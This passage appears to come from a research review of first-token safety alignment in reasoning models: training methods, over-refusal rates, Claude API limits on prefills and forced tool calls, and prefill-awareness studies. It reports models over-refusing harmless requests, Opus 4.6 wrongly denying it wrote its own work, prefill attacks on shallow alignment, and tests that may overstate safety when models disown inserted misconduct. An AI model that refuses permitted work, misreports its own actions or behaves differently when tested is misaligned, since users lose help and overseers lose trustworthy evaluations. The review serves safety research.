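3. A temporary layer tries to predict that probability from the reasoning model's internal states as it reads the request. Its errors train the reasoning model as well as the layer.
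4. At the same time, the model learns from examples that answer harmless requests with a full trace and refuse harmful ones before any trace.

The total loss adds the errors from the last two steps,

$$L = L_{\text{examples}} + \lambda L_{\text{decision}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the decision. After training, the developers discard the classifier and the temporary layer, so the deployed model runs as before and nothing forces its first tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to zero shows how much the examples achieve alone:

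| R1-7B | Harmful compliance, StrongReject | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Examples only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Examples were nearly enough for plain requests, but training the internal states accounted for most of the improvement on disguised ones. Across six models, PreSafe reduced harmful compliance to 2.9% to 7.1% on StrongReject and 14.0% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. On the two models that Chen and colleagues tested for reasoning, maths and science scores stayed close to their original levels.

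Over-refusal is harder to assess. The trained models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, compared with 4.0% to 16.8% for the original models. Alpaca requests rarely sound dangerous, so they would not show whether a model refuses harmless requests that do. The original models' refusal rates are also suspiciously high. Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of the Alpaca requests, but Ri and colleagues found that it refused only 1.1% of XSTest, which is full of alarming wording. The judge may have counted answers that failed for other reasons as refusals.

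### Writing an assessment before committing

*ShallowDefend*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), puts the decision to comply or refuse in the output text, unlike PreSafe, which trains a decision that users never see. At every turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then its decision, then its reply. Like an answer-first schema, this format forces structure at the start of the output, but it places the decision after the assessment.

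Ma and colleagues designed it for conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the last turn. In the simpler version, the model earned 1 point if it wrote a reply and its decision was correct given whether the conversation was known to be harmful, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply stopped the model from earning the point by writing only "refuse". In the other version, a separate model judged the reply, and the trained model could also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

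| Model and version | Safe replies, average of five tests | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Format requested, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Trained on the decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Trained with a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Format requested, no training | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
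| Trained on the decision | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Trained with a judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Ma and colleagues describe over-refusal as "somewhat higher" and treat the increase as a trade-off of a stricter policy. On XSB, a second set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the models trained on the decision refused more than half, so writing an assessment first does not prevent over-refusal.

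The assessment seems to make the decision more precise. Without it, the trained Llama model lost some safety and refused more harmless requests. Removing the decision line but keeping the assessment did far more damage. Safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it dropped below that of the original model. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, and forcing "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training.

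Ma and colleagues measured divergence at each token again, comparing the model before and after training with the same format. The difference was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Training had therefore given the model several sentences to reach a decision, but the reply still depended heavily on one early line, the decision line. The overwriting experiment suggests that the single weak point of shallow alignment has moved to that line, although Ma and colleagues say that it has been removed. They did not test attackers who adapt to the format.

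For the models trained on the decision, general accuracy barely changed, from 66.3% to 66.8% on Llama and from 65.0% to 64.6% on Qwen. These averages include TruthfulQA, but the tests bypassed the chat format, so the models answered without writing an assessment or a decision. Like the first MMLU results for SAFEPATH, the scores show that training preserved the models' knowledge, but not whether the new opening affects factual answers.

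A model can also give answers that fall between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 with a reward based on the whole output. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct help or a useful safe alternative. Compared with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, its mistakes were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement. But rewarding the full answer encourages safety beyond the opening, which shallow alignment does not.

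### Introductory phrases in the training data

Developers can also influence how a model begins its responses through the examples they train it on. Tomar and colleagues found that their stock phrases lowered multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA and had mixed effects on its open-ended questions. They trained separate versions of their models for safety, maths and coding. The table compares models trained on data with no stock phrases with models trained on data with a phrase in every example. Higher scores are better throughout.

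| Test | R1-1.5B: none | R1-1.5B: all | R1-7B: none | R1-7B: all | R1-8B: none | R1-8B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 6.0% | 5.0% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| School maths, GSM8K | 55.0% | 51.7% | 87.7% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 72.3% |
| Competition maths, MATH500 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
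| Coding, MBPP | 31.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

The paper concludes that phrases help safety and mathematical reasoning but not coding or factuality. The two larger models gave more safe answers, but the smallest gained almost nothing, and the maths gain comes almost entirely from one model on one test. Most tests had only 200 to 300 questions, so none of these differences is clearly larger than chance could produce. The results also did not improve steadily as the share of examples containing a phrase increased.

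Tomar and colleagues suggest that the phrases matter because they are hard to predict and so produce large training updates. In the maths data, "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.6, compared with 2.1 for all tokens. That corresponds to a probability of about three in a million, so the models seem to have barely learned to produce the word. This is further evidence that the phrases were attached to the questions rather than the responses.

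## What deployed interfaces let developers force

Many experiments that inserted the start of a response used open-weight models, because researchers who run a model themselves control the text it continues. Developers who use a model through a provider's API can force only what the provider allows. Prefills and forced tool calls both fix the first tokens of a response, but in 2026 Anthropic withdrew them from most new Claude models.

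### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in which the developer writes the start of the response and the model continues it, to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a model in character during role-play. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6, requests that include a prefill return an error. Older models still accept prefills, but Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them that Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists as a current model.

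The change to tool calls came seven months later. A developer can let the model choose whether to call a tool, forbid calls, require a call to any available tool, or require a call to a named one. Starting with Fable 5.1, requiring a call returns an error on most new models. The launch dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Claude model | Launch in 2026 | Prefill | Forced tool call |
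|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Rejected | Accepted |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Rejected | Accepted |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Rejected | Accepted |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Rejected | Rejected |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Rejected | Rejected |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Can return an error | Accepted |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Rejected | Rejected |

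(On models that let developers set a fixed budget for thinking, Anthropic's term for the reasoning trace, forced calls also fail when that setting is on.)

Anthropic justifies removing prefills by saying that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of them unnecessary. That explains why developers can manage without prefills, but not why Anthropic removed them. Anthropic announced the end of forced tool calls in its release notes and in *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* without giving a reason. Always-on thinking does not explain this second change, because Fable 5 also always has thinking on and accepts forced calls.

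A forced tool call is a kind of prefill. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API fills in the start of the response, so the model begins the call with no explanation or thinking before it. Developers using Fable 5 cannot write their own prefill, but they can therefore still trigger one by forcing a tool call.

*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial since updated for Haiku 5.5, shows the effect of forcing a tool call. The model received the message "Holy cow, I just made the most incredible meal!" and had access to a tool for recording sentiment scores. When it could choose whether to call the tool, it used 159 thinking tokens and then asked what the user had made. When it had to call the tool, it used no thinking tokens and recorded a positive score of 0.95. In another example, the model had to call a tool but could pick one that sent the user a text message. When the user wrote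 gibberish, it used that tool to reply that it had not understood. A model forced to call a tool can therefore still abstain if one of the tools lets it say so.

Anthropic states that testing has shown forced calls "should not reduce performance", but it gives no figures and does not describe the tasks. Fan found that a forced call cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on hard maths problems, but that is a different company's model, so the finding does not refute Anthropic's statement. Documentation is good evidence of which requests an API accepts, but only an experiment can show how a restriction affects accuracy.

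Documentation can be out of date even about what an API accepts. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, an undated guide covering Opus 4.6 and 4.7, says that Claude will continue a final message written in the model's turn. But in June 2026, a user of a Google coding product posted in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had returned the error "This model does not support assistant message prefill." Anthropic's account is therefore probably correct.

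### What structured outputs still enforce

Anthropic still lets developers enforce a schema on the model's reply or on the arguments of a tool call. It introduced this feature in a public beta in November 2025 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and ended the beta a week before launching Opus 4.6. On models that reject forced calls, developers can still guarantee that a call has valid arguments, but not that the model will make one. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests replacing a forced call with a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to call the tool.

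According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the API automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describing the required JSON format. Developers therefore cannot enforce a format without also requesting it, so they cannot separate the effects of the two as Lee and colleagues did in *The Format Tax*.

Field order follows the schema, except that required fields come before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "explanation" before a required "answer", the model will still write the answer first. Marking both fields as required prevents this. OpenAI's system avoids the problem by requiring every field.

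Anthropic warns that a field asking Claude for its thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal under the company's rules against copying its models' outputs. It advises asking for a short explanation instead. This limits the use of reasoning fields, a remedy that worked well in experiments, although a model that has already written a reasoning trace needs them less.

An answer-first schema rarely constrains Fable 5.2's first tokens at its default setting, because the model thinks before almost every reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that even an instruction to answer without deliberating did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. Most other recent Claude models may answer directly when a question looks easy, and developers can switch off the initial thinking on Sonnet 5.5, so a short factual question could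 still get an immediate answer from these models.

Anthropic also limits how many fields can be allowed to be empty. Across the schemas in one request, at most 16 fields may accept alternative types, such as text or null, and at most 24 may be optional. A large form in which any value could be missing may exceed both limits. Anthropic suggests making fields required where possible, but when a document may lack a value, requiring its field removes one way to leave it empty.

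If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the response is marked as a refusal and does not have to fit the schema. Software must check for this marker before reading the fields. The exception does not cover missing information, so a schema for invoices still needs to allow an empty due date.

### Other providers and open-weight models

Other providers besides Anthropic also restrict prefills. Hahm and colleagues could not insert text into the responses of GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Fan could, however, force function calls on GPT-4o mini. These are older models, so the results do not establish what OpenAI or Google allows on its newest ones. OpenAI recommends structured outputs, among other features, for getting the best results from GPT-5.5.

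Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can insert any opening and apply any mask that their software supports. Some hosted models also accept prefills. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found 22 that did so through OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers.

### Pursuing safety without a prefix

Developers cannot force the visible response to start with a safety phrase on recent Claude models that reject prefills. Even before 2026, they could not use a prefill to start Claude's reasoning trace with one, because Anthropic did not support prefilling with extended thinking. The untrained version of SAFEPATH therefore has no direct equivalent on these models.

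The restriction also blocks attacks that exploit shallow safety alignment by starting the model's turn with the beginning of a harmful answer. Anthropic does not give this as a reason for the change.

Instructions are the most direct substitute for a safety prefix. Anthropic recommends using the system prompt or the user's message for text that developers used to prefill. An instruction leaves the model free to choose its first token and can be much weaker than a prefix, as Hahm and colleagues found with their Llama web agent.

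Providers can also train the model or add separate checks. Fable 5 has classifiers that examine requests and monitor responses as the model writes them. When a classifier declines a request, the API reports a refusal, and developers can have another model try it. These checks do not depend on how the response begins, but they can still make mistakes.

### Whether models notice inserted text

Where prefills remain available, developers often assume that the model treats them as its own words. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. Eight of the 22 models had enough stable preferences for the study.

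The researchers then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice. They used three kinds:

1. A passage of reasoning, cut off mid-sentence. For closed models, it went into a visible block labelled as thinking.
2. About the first 25 words of an answer, also cut off mid-sentence.
3. A complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

After the model continued from the inserted text, the researchers asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. They also recorded whether the continuation moved away from the choice that the inserted text supported.

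Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on the kind of text, and never disowned its own text. Its best balanced accuracy was therefore about 68%, the average of 35% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. With prompts designed to draw out this ability, it identified up to 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models in advance also made them disown more of their own text. Only four of the eight models did better than chance in the main test.

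Noticing an insertion and resisting it often came apart, as the results for Opus 4.5 show.

| Inserted text | Noticed but followed | Resisted but not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

Resistance to a prefill depended strongly on whether the text opposed the model's usual preference, while detection depended more on style. Having a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to notice it, but had little consistent effect on resistance. A model that follows a prefill may therefore still disown it when asked, and one that departs from it may only be returning to its usual preference.

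These findings qualify Cappelletti and colleagues' description of a prefill as text that the model treats as previously generated content. Models do continue from a prefill, but some can also tell that they did not write it. The findings may not apply to neutral prefills, because an opening brace or "The answer is" gives a model much less style or opinion to recognise than 25 words of argument. A safety phrase that a model would not normally write could be easier to notice, but whether noticing it would weaken its effect is unknown.

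Prefill awareness matters more for safety tests that insert misconduct into a model's earlier turns and check whether the model continues it. In one such test, Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted turns 88% of the time. If the model stops misbehaving because it detects that it didn't write those turns, the test may overstate its safety. But Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts of the model's own misconduct, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown those.

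Asking a model who wrote a transcript can also give misleading results. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. In a more controlled test, 14 models saw the same conversations with either the original turn or a replacement. Opus 4.6 distinguished them best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers instead asked models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 objected to replaced turns, and only rarely.

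Researchers can still run tests of this last kind on newer Claude models, because Anthropic bans only partial responses at the end of a request. They can write the model's earlier turns, but by default Fable 5.2 returns an error if they edit a conversation and then send back the model's thinking from after the edited point.
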